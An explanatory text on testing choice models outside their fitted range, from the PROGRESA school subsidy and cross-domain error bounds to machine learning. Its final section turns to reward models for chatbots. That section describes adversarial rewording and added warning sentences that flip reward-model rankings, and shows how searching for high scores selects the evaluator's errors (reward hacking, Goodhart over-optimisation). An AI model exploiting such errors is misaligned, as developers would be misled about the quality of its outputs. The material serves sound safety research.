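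Economists call this argument the Lucas critique. They usually answer it with a structural model, like the earlier one of working hours under a new tax. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Todd and Wolpin, 2023) uses the term "structural invariance" for the assumption that such a model's underlying parts stay the same when the policy changes.

An ordinary held-out test can't check this assumption if everyone in the data lived under the old policy. Researchers also tend to revise a model until it fits their data, so a good fit to that data is weak evidence. Some economists therefore test their models on people who differ from the original sample in a way that matters.

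*Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2003) describes two early tests. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise studied a firm that in 1982 offered its older workers a bonus to retire. They fitted models to earlier departures and predicted the response to the bonus, and their structural model did better than a purely statistical one. Keane and Wolpin fitted a model of career choice to men aged 16 to 26 and predicted the jobs of men aged 27 to 44. Their structural model was better than a statistical model at forecasting white-collar work but worse at blue-collar work. Todd and Wolpin consider this second test less demanding, because careers follow strong age trends that the model already included.

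### Predicting the effect of a school subsidy

Todd and Wolpin's own test used PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid poor families to keep their children in school. The average payment was $55 a month, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive payments and 186 to go without them at first. Todd and Wolpin fitted their model to families in the villages without payments and to families in the other villages before payments began. They then predicted how much the payments would increase school attendance.

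No family in these data had received a subsidy, so the researchers used the wages that children could earn as a stand-in. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a family has an income of 500 pesos and a child who could earn 100. With a subsidy of 40 for attending school, the family has 600 if the child works and 540 if the child studies. An unsubsidised family with an income of 540 and a child who could earn 60 faces the same choice. A new policy can therefore put families in situations that other families were already in, so the model has to extrapolate much less than it first seems.

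This reasoning assumes that parents treat a peso of subsidy like a peso of wages. Todd and Wolpin couldn't test this assumption without using data from after the programme began. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago used such data and allowed the two kinds of income to have different effects.

The full model is much more complicated than this example. Parents decide each year whether to have another child and whether each older child will study, work or stay at home, taking into account the effects on later years. The model includes three types of household with different preferences and earning power. It reproduced the fall in attendance at the end of primary school but made it too large, at 11.8% for boys instead of 9.2%. It also overestimated the wages of working children, by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls, which is worrying because the model uses wages to stand in for the subsidy.

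Todd and Wolpin report that the predicted effects of Mexico's school subsidy programme were close to the experimental ones. *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico* (Wolpin and Todd, 2006) reaches the same conclusion. Because the government had assigned the villages at random, differences between the two groups of families could not easily explain why a prediction succeeded or failed.

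Expectations could still have distorted the result if some families without payments kept their children in school because they thought they would join the programme later. Todd and Wolpin reasoned that such expectations would affect behaviour in 1998 but not in 1997, before the programme started. Their model fitted both years about equally well, so they found no strong sign of this effect. Attanasio and colleagues found mixed evidence for it.

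Todd and Wolpin then used the model to look for a payment schedule that would increase schooling more at a similar cost. They also predicted the effects of a single bonus for finishing junior secondary school and of payments with no school requirement. The experiment supports these predictions only indirectly, because no village tried any of those policies. Predictions about lifetime family size are even further from what the researchers could check.

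Some comparisons with experiments have gone less well. In the 1970s, American experiments gave poor families a guaranteed income that shrank as they earned more. Todd and Wolpin cite a review which found that estimates from ordinary data somewhat overstated how strongly working hours respond to taxes. The experiments also had flaws, so the disagreement doesn't show conclusively which estimates were wrong.

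There is also a statistical objection to keeping so much data out of the fit. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* accepts that the practice is intuitively appealing but argues that it is "not well grounded". Choices made under the new policy are often the most informative ones available, and a researcher who saves them for the test can't use them to improve the weights. Todd and Wolpin suggest testing the model first and then refitting it to all the data. This makes the final weights more precise, but those weights have not been tested on new data.

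### How rarely researchers check

Tests like these are unusual. Parady, Ory and Walker (2020), in *The overreliance on statistical goodness-of-fit and under-reliance on model validation*, reviewed transport papers with discrete choice models published between 2014 and 2018:

| What the paper reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Goodness of fit | 92% |
| Some policy-relevant inference | 64.6% |
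| Any validation | 18.1% |
| Validation within the same setting | 14.2% |
| Validation in a different setting | 4% |

Many more papers drew conclusions relevant to policy than tested their models in any way. Parady and colleagues want journals to require validation. Dixit and colleagues suggest that researchers often lack suitable data, though travel cards now make validation much cheaper in cities that have them.

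There have been too few tests to tell how often choice models succeed outside their fitted range. Successful forecasts may also be more likely to become famous, and the history of the 6.3% shows how a forecast can seem more accurate as people retell it. A researcher who plans such a test should publish the forecast before the change happens, along with the size of error that would count as failure.

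### What the successful forecasts share

In the forecasts that did well, people faced new situations made up of familiar elements. Amsterdam's passengers already used metros, and Mexican parents already chose between school and paid work for their children. The changes were also fairly modest, because the models predicted the behaviour of similar people within a few months or years of the original data. The forecasts were most reliable for group-level figures, such as the share of passengers on the metro or the average effect of a subsidy.

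All three conditions are met when forecasting how the same public would split over a new list of ordinary kidney patients, but none are met when forecasting what one surgeon in another country would decide about one child.

Walking to BART also seemed to meet the conditions. Every feature in the model was familiar, since commuters already walked to stops, waited and rode, and the weights on those features remained accurate. The forecast was still wrong by a factor of 12 because of something the model didn't record. The hospital could make the same mistake if it began offering some patients kidneys from pigs. The survey's weights on years of life and dependents would still apply, but the survey has no data on how people feel about an animal's organ.

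## Measuring error on whole domains left out of the fit

The BART forecast tested one model on one new railway, so it can't show how large an error to expect from the next forecast. A researcher who has choices from many domains can run this kind of test dozens of times, each time fitting the model in some domains and predicting choices in another. The spread of the errors indicates how well the model is likely to do in a new domain.

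### From a table of errors to a guarantee

Suppose that researchers have run the kidney survey in Britain, Japan and Brazil. They fit the model to one country's answers, use it to predict how another country's respondents divide between the patients, and repeat this for every ordered pair of countries. The (invented) errors, in percentage points, are:

| Fitted in | Tested in Britain | Tested in Japan | Tested in Brazil |
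|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | – | 6 | 9 |
| Japan | 8 | – | 14 |
| Brazil | 10 | 12 | – |

A Canadian hospital now picks one of the three fitted models at random. If Canada could just as easily have been any of the four countries, there is at least a 50% chance that the hospital's error will be no larger than 14 points, the largest in the table. Among the errors for all 12 ordered pairs of the four countries, the largest involves two countries, and there is a 2 in 4 chance that Canada is neither of them. In that case the largest error is already in the table, so the hospital's error can't exceed 14 points.

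In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. The analyst collects data from n domains, fits the model on r of them, tests it on another, and repeats this for every possible selection. The analyst then pools all the errors and finds a high percentile τ, such as the 95th. The chance that the error in a new domain will not exceed this percentile is at least

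τ × (n − r) / (n + 1)

For a forecast interval that also has a lower limit, running for example from the 5th percentile to the 95th, they give a guarantee of

(2τ − 1) × (n − r) / (n + 1)

With 44 domains, one of them used for fitting, and τ = 0.95, this is 0.90 × 43/45 = 86%. With two domains, it is 0.90 × 1/3 = 30%.

The one-sided guarantee is safer to use, because the two-sided formula can fail when there are very few domains. If there are only two, A and B, and the error from A to B happens to equal the error from B to A, the interval is a single number, which a new error will almost never match exactly. With 44 domains the problem is small. The one-sided guarantee is 91%, so a new error has at most a 9.2% chance of lying above the interval and, by the same argument, at most a 9.2% chance of lying below it. The two-sided guarantee is therefore still 82%.

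None of these formulas includes the number of respondents. Another million answers from Britain, Japan and Brazil would make the weights in each country's model more precise, but the guarantee for Canada would stay at 50%. The researchers would need 19 countries to be 90% sure that a new error will not exceed the largest one observed.

The guarantee also holds on average over all the domains that might have turned up, and it doesn't limit how far an error can exceed the percentile.

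### When the new domain is known to differ

The guarantee assumes that the domains are exchangeable. They can differ by any amount, as long as the analyst has no reason in advance to expect the new one to differ from the others in a particular way. A steady trend over time breaks this assumption. So does choosing sites where a programme was likely to work, which Allcott found in experiments on household energy use, as Andrews and colleagues note.

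An analyst who knows how the new domains differ from those in the data can adjust the error estimate to match. If people from countries like Brazil are twice as common among future users as in the data, the analyst gives double weight to the errors in predicting choices in Brazil.

Often the analyst can only bound how much the mix of domains differs between the data and the new cases. Suppose each kind of domain is between 1/Γ and Γ times as likely among the new cases as in the data. The analyst then takes the highest percentile that any weighting within those limits could produce, and the guarantee becomes τ × (n − r) / (n + Γ²). With 44 domains and τ = 0.95, the guarantee falls from 91% when Γ is 1 to 85% when Γ is 2 and 59% when Γ is 5.

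No value of Γ is large enough to cover a kind of domain that could never have appeared in the data. For example, if every kidney survey was about adults, the errors between surveys do not bound the error for a children's hospital.

### Economic models against machine learning

Andrews and colleagues applied the procedure to their data on how much people think gambles are worth. Their 44 domains were subject pools from 14 papers, with an average of about 2,750 answers each. They compared expected utility theory, with one adjustable number, and prospect theory, with four, to two machine-learning algorithms. The algorithms were a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies most on answers to similar gambles.

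Within a single pool, each algorithm predicted held-out answers better than both economic models in 38 of the 44 cases. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility theory's was 21% larger.

The results changed when the researchers fitted each model in one pool and tested it in another. The table gives the 5th and 95th percentiles of the errors, first in dollars and then as a multiple of the error of the best model fitted directly to the new pool:

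| Model | Error in dollars | Multiple of the best model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.56 to 16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 |
| Prospect theory | 2.46 to 15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 |
| Random forest | 2.71 to 31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | 2.75 to 33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 |

When the transfer went well, the choice of method hardly mattered. But the upper limits in dollars were about twice as high for the algorithms as for the economic models. The random forest beat prospect theory in about 35% of the pairs of pools, but rarely by much, and in one pair its error was almost 33 times as large as prospect theory's. Expected utility theory, which had done worst within pools, had the lowest upper limit in the right-hand column.

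The errors beyond the 95th percentile were very large for every method. The largest was about $28,000 for prospect theory and $42,500 for the random forest, presumably because some study used far larger prizes than the rest. The interval for prospect theory had an upper limit of $16, so someone who read only the interval would not know about these errors.

The economic models kept their advantage when Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as a domain. The advantage shrank but remained when they fitted the models on three pools at a time. They also allowed the new pools to differ from the old ones by any factor Γ, and prospect theory's worst-case limit was still lower at every percentile from the median up. But under the weighting that most favoured the random forest, prospect theory was sure to have the lower dollar error only from about the 95th percentile up. These checks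 reweight the same 44 pools, so they can't measure error in a kind of pool that is absent from all 14 papers.

Andrews and colleagues cite a similar result from Gechter and colleagues, who found that structural models produced better cash-transfer policy recommendations for new places than machine learning did.

### New gambles or new people

Andrews and colleagues tested whether the flexible algorithms did badly because they had learned quirks of one subject pool that other pools didn't share. They used a study that had asked people in 30 countries about almost exactly the same 28 gambles. When they transferred models between these countries, all the methods had nearly the same dollar errors. If learning quirks had been the main problem, the flexible algorithms should have done badly here too.

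They then regrouped the same answers into 24 domains, each containing every country's answers to a single gamble, so a model fitted to one gamble had to predict the answers to another. The economic models' advantage was even larger than in the main comparison.

Suppose that people value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A model in which the utility of z dollars is z^a fits this answer when 0.5 × 10^a = 3^a, which gives a = 0.576. (Andrews and colleagues, who devised the example, print a parameter of 0.64, which does not give $3.) A decision tree fitted to the same answer predicts $3 for every gamble.

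Now suppose a second group of people values the same gamble at $4. Both methods predict $3 and are wrong by $1. This is model shift, and the economist's formula doesn't reduce the error, because nothing in the first group's answer indicates that the second group would be less cautious.

Next, people face a new gamble that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. The formula gives

0.1 × 20^0.576 + 0.9 × 10^0.576 ≈ 3.95

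which is the utility of about $10.90. If people value the gamble at $11, the economist is almost exactly right and the tree is wrong by $8. This is covariate shift. The formula helps because it relates the new gamble to the old one, while the tree has only an answer to repeat.

The test with one gamble per domain put the algorithms at a disadvantage, since an algorithm fitted to one gamble can't learn how the answers depend on prizes or probabilities. But the economic models also predicted better when the researchers fitted every method to three or five gambles. The range of the data mattered in the main comparison too. In three of the 44 pools, every gamble had the same two prizes. When the researchers fitted the models to one of these pools, the random forest's error was on average 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools.

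So a model with the right structure can be much better at predicting choices between new options, but not at predicting how new people choose between familiar ones. The form of the model matters a great deal if the hospital wants to apply the kidney weights to patients with more years to gain. But a more principled formula won't make up for having no Canadian answers if the hospital wants to predict how Canadians would judge the same patients.

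The result also doesn't show which structure to trust. In the example, a rule that multiplies each prize by its probability and adds the results predicts $11 exactly, without any fitting. The economist's advantage comes largely from knowing what prizes and probabilities are, since it would be unreasonable to value a gamble between $10 and $20 at $3. There is no comparable rule for how many years of life a dependent is worth. The linear kidney formula and the one that is flat after 25 years both have plenty of structure, but they make different predictions about the 60-year patient.

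### Adding theory to a flexible model

*Logit neural-network utility* (Hsieh, Ke and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It computes each option's utility with a small neural network and puts the result into the logit formula. Some parts of the network represent known psychological effects, such as the extra appeal of a guaranteed prize. The model predicted choices in a public forecasting competition better than expected utility theory and prospect theory did, mainly for gambles that mixed gains with losses. The psychological parts reduced overfitting and improved the predictions considerably. The fitting and test choices came from the same competition, so this was an ordinary held-out test.

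*Teaching Economics to the Machines* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) first trained a network on artificial data from an economic model of option prices, then continued the training on real prices. This network predicted much better than either the economic model or a network trained on real prices alone. The gains were especially large in small samples, in unstable markets, and when the economic model was only slightly wrong. The result for unstable markets is the most relevant to extrapolation, but the network predicted market prices, not individual choices, so the evidence for choice models is indirect.

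### A huge data set from one source

A data set can cover thousands of options and still come from a single domain. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared two collections of choices between gambles. One came from laboratory experiments at two Israeli universities, where 446 people faced 150 choice problems. The other, choices13k, covered more than 13,000 problems answered by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

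Thomas and colleagues fitted neural networks to each collection and tested them on both. They first trained the networks in the table on artificial data from a psychological model, because the laboratory collection was too small to use alone. The errors, converted here from mean squared error, are the typical gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual share choosing an option:

| Network | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
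|---|---|---|
| Fitted to laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Fitted to online choices | 12 | 10 |
| Fitted to laboratory choices, with added noise | 12 | 12 |

Each network did well on new problems from its own source and much worse on problems from the other source. Fitting to the larger collection did not prevent this. Without training on artificial data, the network fitted to the online choices had an error of 14 points on the laboratory choices, compared with 12 for a random forest fitted to the same online choices and also given features suggested by psychological research.

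To find out how the two groups differed, Thomas and colleagues examined where the two networks' predictions differed. The prizes and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in the difference between the predictions. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in average payoff, raised this to 49%. The predictions differed most when one option was clearly better, because the online workers chose the better option less consistently. When one gamble was at least as good as the other in every respect, usually 84% to 100% of the laboratory participants chose it, compared with 62% to 97% of the online workers.

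This pattern suggested that the online choices were noisier. Thomas and colleagues therefore kept the laboratory network but assumed that 28% of online workers guess at random. They assumed that the rest choose as the laboratory participants did, but with their log-odds multiplied by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 90% of people will choose an option, the adjusted prediction is 72%. The adjustment closed more than half of the gap in squared error between the laboratory network and the networks fitted to online choices.

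Much of the difference between the collections may therefore be in scale, which is less of a problem for extrapolation than other differences would be because it leaves the ratios between weights unchanged. But Thomas and colleagues had to estimate the two noise figures from the online choices. A forecaster without online data would not have known that an adjustment was needed, and applying it to the laboratory choices raised the error on them from 7 points to 12.

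The same caution applies to *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network on more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 simple games, and it predicted people's choices better than leading theories of strategic behaviour. The games were unusually varied, but that doesn't show how well the network would predict the choices of players recruited in another way.

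### One utility rule for 26 tasks

The tests so far took a model fitted to one group of people, or one set of gambles, and applied it to another. A more ambitious test is whether a single utility rule can predict several kinds of decision, such as taking risks, waiting for money and sharing it.

Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, used the answers of 1,000 American adults to 26 tasks in eight domains. Each task is a list of choices between two options, and a person's answer is the row at which they switch from one option to the other. Aguiar predicted these answers with TabFM, a neural network that Google had trained on artificial tables, without further training. To predict one person's answer to a task, TabFM received that person's other 25 answers and the complete answers of 100 other people.

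Aguiar then replaced the last stage of the network with a much simpler rule. The new rule compresses the network's internal state into 128 numbers and turns them into an ideal answer, using the same set of weights for all 26 tasks. An answer's utility falls with its distance from the ideal.

This rule came within two rows of the correct answer 65.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the complete network and 40.4% for always predicting the population's median answer. When Aguiar fitted the rule without any of a domain's answers and then predicted that domain, the figure was still 63.2%.

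The 63.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because only the rule's weights had to do without the domain. The network still received 100 labelled examples of the very task it was predicting, along with the person's own answers to related tasks. Aguiar also tested the complete network with less information:

| Forecast | Answers withheld | Within two rows | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single utility rule | The person's answer to the task | 65.8% | 40.4% |
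| Single utility rule | Also the domain's answers, when fitting the rule | 63.2% | 40.4% |
| Complete network | All of the person's answers in the domain | 45.8% | 40.3% |
| Complete network | Everyone's answers in the domain | 32.4% | 28.1% |

The last row most closely resembles the situation of a hospital facing a new kind of decision. The network had little advantage there, and its average error (0.277) was almost the same as that of the median forecast (0.281).

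The shared rule also does not amount to a shared set of values. Its utility measures how close an answer is to the one the network's state indicates, so the rule works in every domain partly because the network already represents each task in the same terms. Aguiar describes the result as the transfer of an estimated utility map, and says that judging people's welfare on new menus would also require the network's representation of the options to stay stable.

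The complete network came within two rows 69.9% of the time when it had the person's other answers and the labelled examples. This fell to 32.1% when Aguiar shuffled the other answers between people. Age, income, cognitive test scores and other background information did no better on their own, at 31.6%. This may be the study's most useful result for the hospital, because a few of a new committee member's own choices are likely to predict that member's decisions better than a detailed description of the person.

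### From shared food to shared secrets

Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) reused a set of utility weights in another way in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*. Across six experiments, 1,554 Americans read short stories about two people and judged what the pair's behaviour revealed. In one story, two people at a food truck bite from the same burrito instead of fetching a knife to cut it. Readers might conclude that the two are close, that they badly want the burrito, or that the nearest knife is far away.

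The model assumes that readers think of the pair as choosing according to this formula:

utility = w₁ × desire × satisfaction − w₂ × effort − w₃ × exposure × (1 − intimacy)^γ

Satisfaction is how fully an action gives the pair what they want. Exposure is how vulnerable the action makes them to each other, which matters less the closer they are. The model works backwards from the action to the desire, effort or intimacy that would best explain it.

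Four of the experiments were about food. Chen and colleagues fitted one set of utility weights to these and applied it unchanged to the other two, in which people shared lip balm, slept under one blanket or revealed their salaries. The predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with readers' average judgements. Fitting the weights directly to those two experiments raised the correlation by only 0.011, to 0.988.

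This is encouraging evidence that one utility function can cover different kinds of situation, but the test was fairly easy. The researchers wrote the new stories to match the structure of the food stories, and the readers came from the same online pool. They also re-estimated how strongly readers react to the evidence and how noisy their ratings are. A correlation measures whether the judgements rise and fall together, so it can be high even when their size is wrong. The readers were also explaining other people's behaviour, so the weights describe what Americans think makes sharing uncomfortable, which may differ from what they would share themselves.

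The features also came from outside the fitted model. A language model listed the actions that the pair might have taken instead and rated every action for satisfaction, effort and exposure. Without those ratings, the weights from the burrito stories could not have been used to predict anything about a blanket. Similarly, anyone who wanted to use the kidney weights to decide which diseases deserve research money would first have to score each disease on years of life and dependents. Mistakes in those scores could ruin the forecast even if the weights carried over perfectly.

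## What happens to reward models on new inputs and under optimisation

The developers of a chatbot's reward model don't choose which features of a text affect its score. The score may depend partly on something unrelated to quality, and may therefore be inaccurate on new kinds of text. Separately, when developers search for the answers with the highest scores, they tend to select ones the model overrates, even among familiar kinds of text.

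### Features that only accompany the preferred answer

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the robot picks up either a large red box or a small blue one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that people prefer the large red box 88% of the time, which means a utility difference of 2.0. Any weights on size and redness that add up to 2.0 fit these choices equally well. If the fitted weights are 0.5 for size and 1.5 for redness, the model predicts that only 27% of people will prefer a large blue box to a small red one, but 88% still will, because only size matters to them.

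Researchers call this causal confusion. Tien and colleagues showed in 2022 that reward models often come to rely on such features, and Hwang and colleagues tested a remedy. In their simulations, a robot arm handles one of two cubes, and the preferred behaviour is always to handle the larger one. During fitting, the larger cube has the same colour in every comparison for a given task. The table shows how often reward models that work from images ranked pairs correctly after the researchers swapped the colours:

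| Task | Standard model, one task | Standard model, four tasks | Model with reasons, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Push | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Place | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pull | 5% | 59% | 98% |

The single-task model for pulling ranked every held-out pair correctly before the swap but only 5% afterwards, which means its scores depended almost entirely on colour. Fitting one model to all four tasks probably helped because the larger cube was red in two of them and blue in the other two.

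The models in the last column also received a reason with each comparison, which was that the cube was larger. The method splits the model's internal description of the robot's behaviour into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and fits the model so that only the first part explains the preference. In a similar test, the background colour was correlated with the better behaviour. After the colours were swapped, a standard model fitted to two tasks ranked 37% and 23% of pairs correctly, while a model given reasons ranked 79% and 90%.

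More comparisons of the same kind do little to make up for a lack of reasons. In a version of the cube test without images, doubling the comparisons from 1,000 to 2,000 per task barely improved the standard model, while a model trained with reasons rose from 82% to 91% on picking up the larger cube. The model with reasons still reached 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons included one. However, a computer program generated all these preferences and reasons, so every reason was true. People can be wrong about why they chose something, and a wrong reason could lead the model to rely on the wrong feature.

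### New prompts, answers and annotators

For text, length is an obvious candidate for such a feature. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, counted how often people or automated judges preferred the longer answer in six data sets. The longer answer was preferred in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34% of pairs in RAIL, a harmlessness data set. A model that simply gave longer answers higher scores would beat chance on the first and do much worse than chance on the second.

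Information about length can still improve performance on a held-out test. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave ten language models explicit measures of each answer's length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt and signs of refusal. This raised their scores on a standard measure of ranking quality, where 0.5 is chance, from below 0.74 to as high as 0.84. None of the test pairs came from other data sets.

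Le and colleagues measured transfer between data sets directly. They fitted reward models to one data set and tested them on others that were also about helpfulness, or also about harmlessness. The table shows how often a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ranked pairs correctly after training on the original preference labels:

| Fitted to | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
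|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Models fitted to other data were on average 5.2 percentage points less accurate than models fitted to the target data, across all six data sets and two families of models.

The study mainly examined weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from the original labels and then labels new pairs for a larger model. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. On held-out pairs from the same source, the larger model was only 1.0 point behind one trained on the original labels. On other data sets, it was 6.4 points behind a model trained on those data sets. Most of this gap came from the change of data set, since the weak labels added only about 1.2 points. Le and colleagues reduced the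 gap to 5.5 points by penalising the larger model for moving its internal representations far from where they started.

These figures don't show how much of the loss comes from irrelevant features. The data sets also differ in who judged the answers and how. HelpSteer3 contains graded judgements from several annotators, while UltraFeedback uses GPT-4's judgements. The tests therefore combine covariate shift with model shift, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the causes.

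### Changing the words but not the meaning

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes how reward models can fail even when the annotators and topics stay the same. The researchers took pairs that a reward model ranked correctly and identified the words that most affected its scores. They had GPT-4o replace these with words of similar meaning, repeating the process until the ranking flipped, up to 15 times. This flipped 41% of the rankings in Anthropic's harmlessness data for a leading 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, and 53% for Beaver-7B, a model trained specifically for safety.

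The researchers also added a sentence to each answer, warning that the better one might be harmful and saying that the worse one was helpful and safe. This flipped 36% of the Skywork model's rankings and 76% of Beaver-7B's. It is debatable whether such a sentence leaves the meaning unchanged, since a person might reasonably be wary of an answer that comes with a warning.

Random rewording would presumably flip far fewer rankings than this procedure, which looked for words that would flip them. The Skywork model had also ranked only 62% of the original pairs correctly, so many of its scores may already have been close. But training a chatbot is also a search for wordings that raise the score, so these deliberate attacks are relevant to it. The better of the paper's two repairs restored the correct ranking in 81% of the Skywork pairs that the added sentences had flipped, but neither restored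 more than 30% of those flipped by rewording.

### Searching for the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers whose true values follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores each answer as its true value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The scores rank 75% of random pairs correctly, about as well as the Llama models did on their own data.

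The developers keep the answer with the highest score. The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and therefore a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. For normal distributions, the expected true value of an answer with a given score is

score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

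The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true value averages about 2.3 and half of the apparent gain is error. This can happen without the chatbot deliberately exploiting errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the same point about AI training, where just keeping high-scoring outputs can select for the evaluator's mistakes.

The search still helped, since an answer picked at random has an average true value of 0. Scores without errors would have given 3.24. A developer who only wants a better answer may be satisfied with 2.3, but a developer who expects 4.6 could approve a product that isn't good enough.

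Unfamiliar answers make the problem worse. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are of a new kind. Their true values have the same spread, but the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. On average, the highest-scoring of the 500 familiar answers has a score of about 4.3 and a true value of about 2.1. The highest-scoring of the 500 new answers has an average score of about 9.6 but an average true value of only about 1.0, so the search will nearly always pick a new answer. The reward model's errors on the new answers still average zero, but because they are larger in both directions, the new answers get most of the top scores.

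### When a few errors are enormous

In the first example, a wider search always finds a better answer on average. This can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning roughly that very large errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose each error is greater than x with probability 1/x², for every x above 1. One error in 10,000 is then above 100. The table compares the two cases, with the winner's median score in the heavy-tailed case and averages elsewhere:

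| Answers searched | Winning score, normal errors | Its true value | Winning score, heavy-tailed errors | Its true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 12 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 38 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 1,200 | 0.003 |

Hardly any answer has a true value above 4, so a score of 38 is almost certainly due to an error. The highest-scoring answer is the one with the largest error, so its true value is close to that of a random answer.

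Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general results of this kind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The results assume that errors are independent of true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values have sufficiently lighter tails, the expected true value above a score threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and true value has no upper limit, this expected value rises without limit.

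The penalty for moving far from a chatbot's original behaviour, which developers usually hope will avoid the worst errors, may not help when errors are heavy-tailed. Developers measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, taken over the answers that the new chatbot gives. In the example, answers with errors above 1,000,000 have a probability of one in a trillion. If the chatbot gives such an answer once in every 1,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least about 1,000, while the KL divergence is only 0.02. With the normal errors, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 250,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed rewards there is always some way to get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence, but they don't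 prove that training will find it.

Reward models in use at the time showed little sign of heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chatbot with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and the scores were close to a normal distribution. They also searched for sequences of words with extreme scores. Using the best sequence in 1% of replies would have raised the average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. Light-tailed scores on sampled texts suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed. The reassuring theorems also assume that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

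### Low average error and large losses

Making the reward model's average error very small may not rule out such problems, because the error can still be large on options that are rare in the training data. If the average size of the error on the training distribution is 0.01, an answer that makes up one thousandth of that distribution can have an error of at most 0.01 / 0.001 = 10, but an answer that makes up one millionth of it can have an error of 10,000.

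If every option has a probability of at least p in the data and the average error is ε, no single error exceeds ε/p. The regret is the true value of the best option minus that of the option the search selects. It is at most 2ε/p, because at worst the model underrates the best option by ε/p and overrates the selected one by the same amount. With two equally common options and an average error of 0.01, the regret is at most 0.04. If the options are all possible 100-word answers, most have a probability so close to zero that the limit is too large to be useful.

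In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues prove versions of both statements for reinforcement learning. A sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can meet that level and still produce a policy with high regret. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as a chatbot's way of answering. They call this an error–regret mismatch and show that similar problems persist when a penalty keeps the policy close to its original behaviour.

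If training could make no answer more than five times as likely as before, the reward model's average error could grow at most fivefold. A limit on the KL divergence gives much weaker protection, because the divergence is an average. Picking the best of 1,000 answers has a KL divergence of about 5.9 by the usual formula. A chatbot with the same divergence could give one particular answer in nearly half of its replies, even if that answer used to appear once in a million. Capping the scores helps because it limits how much any single error can add to the average error.

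Errors in the reward model also have a larger effect when the penalty is weaker. The ideal policy under a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ). If the reward model overrates an answer by 1 point, that answer's probability relative to a correctly scored one is 7 times too high when λ is 0.5 and 22,000 times too high when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

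### Over-optimisation in experiments

The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper first posted in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a fixed "gold" reward model played the role of people. It labelled pairs of answers, the researchers fitted a second reward model to those labels, and they then optimised against the second model while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the score they were optimising went up. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

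R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data. According to this formula, the whole gain has disappeared when d is 2.7 times its value at the peak.

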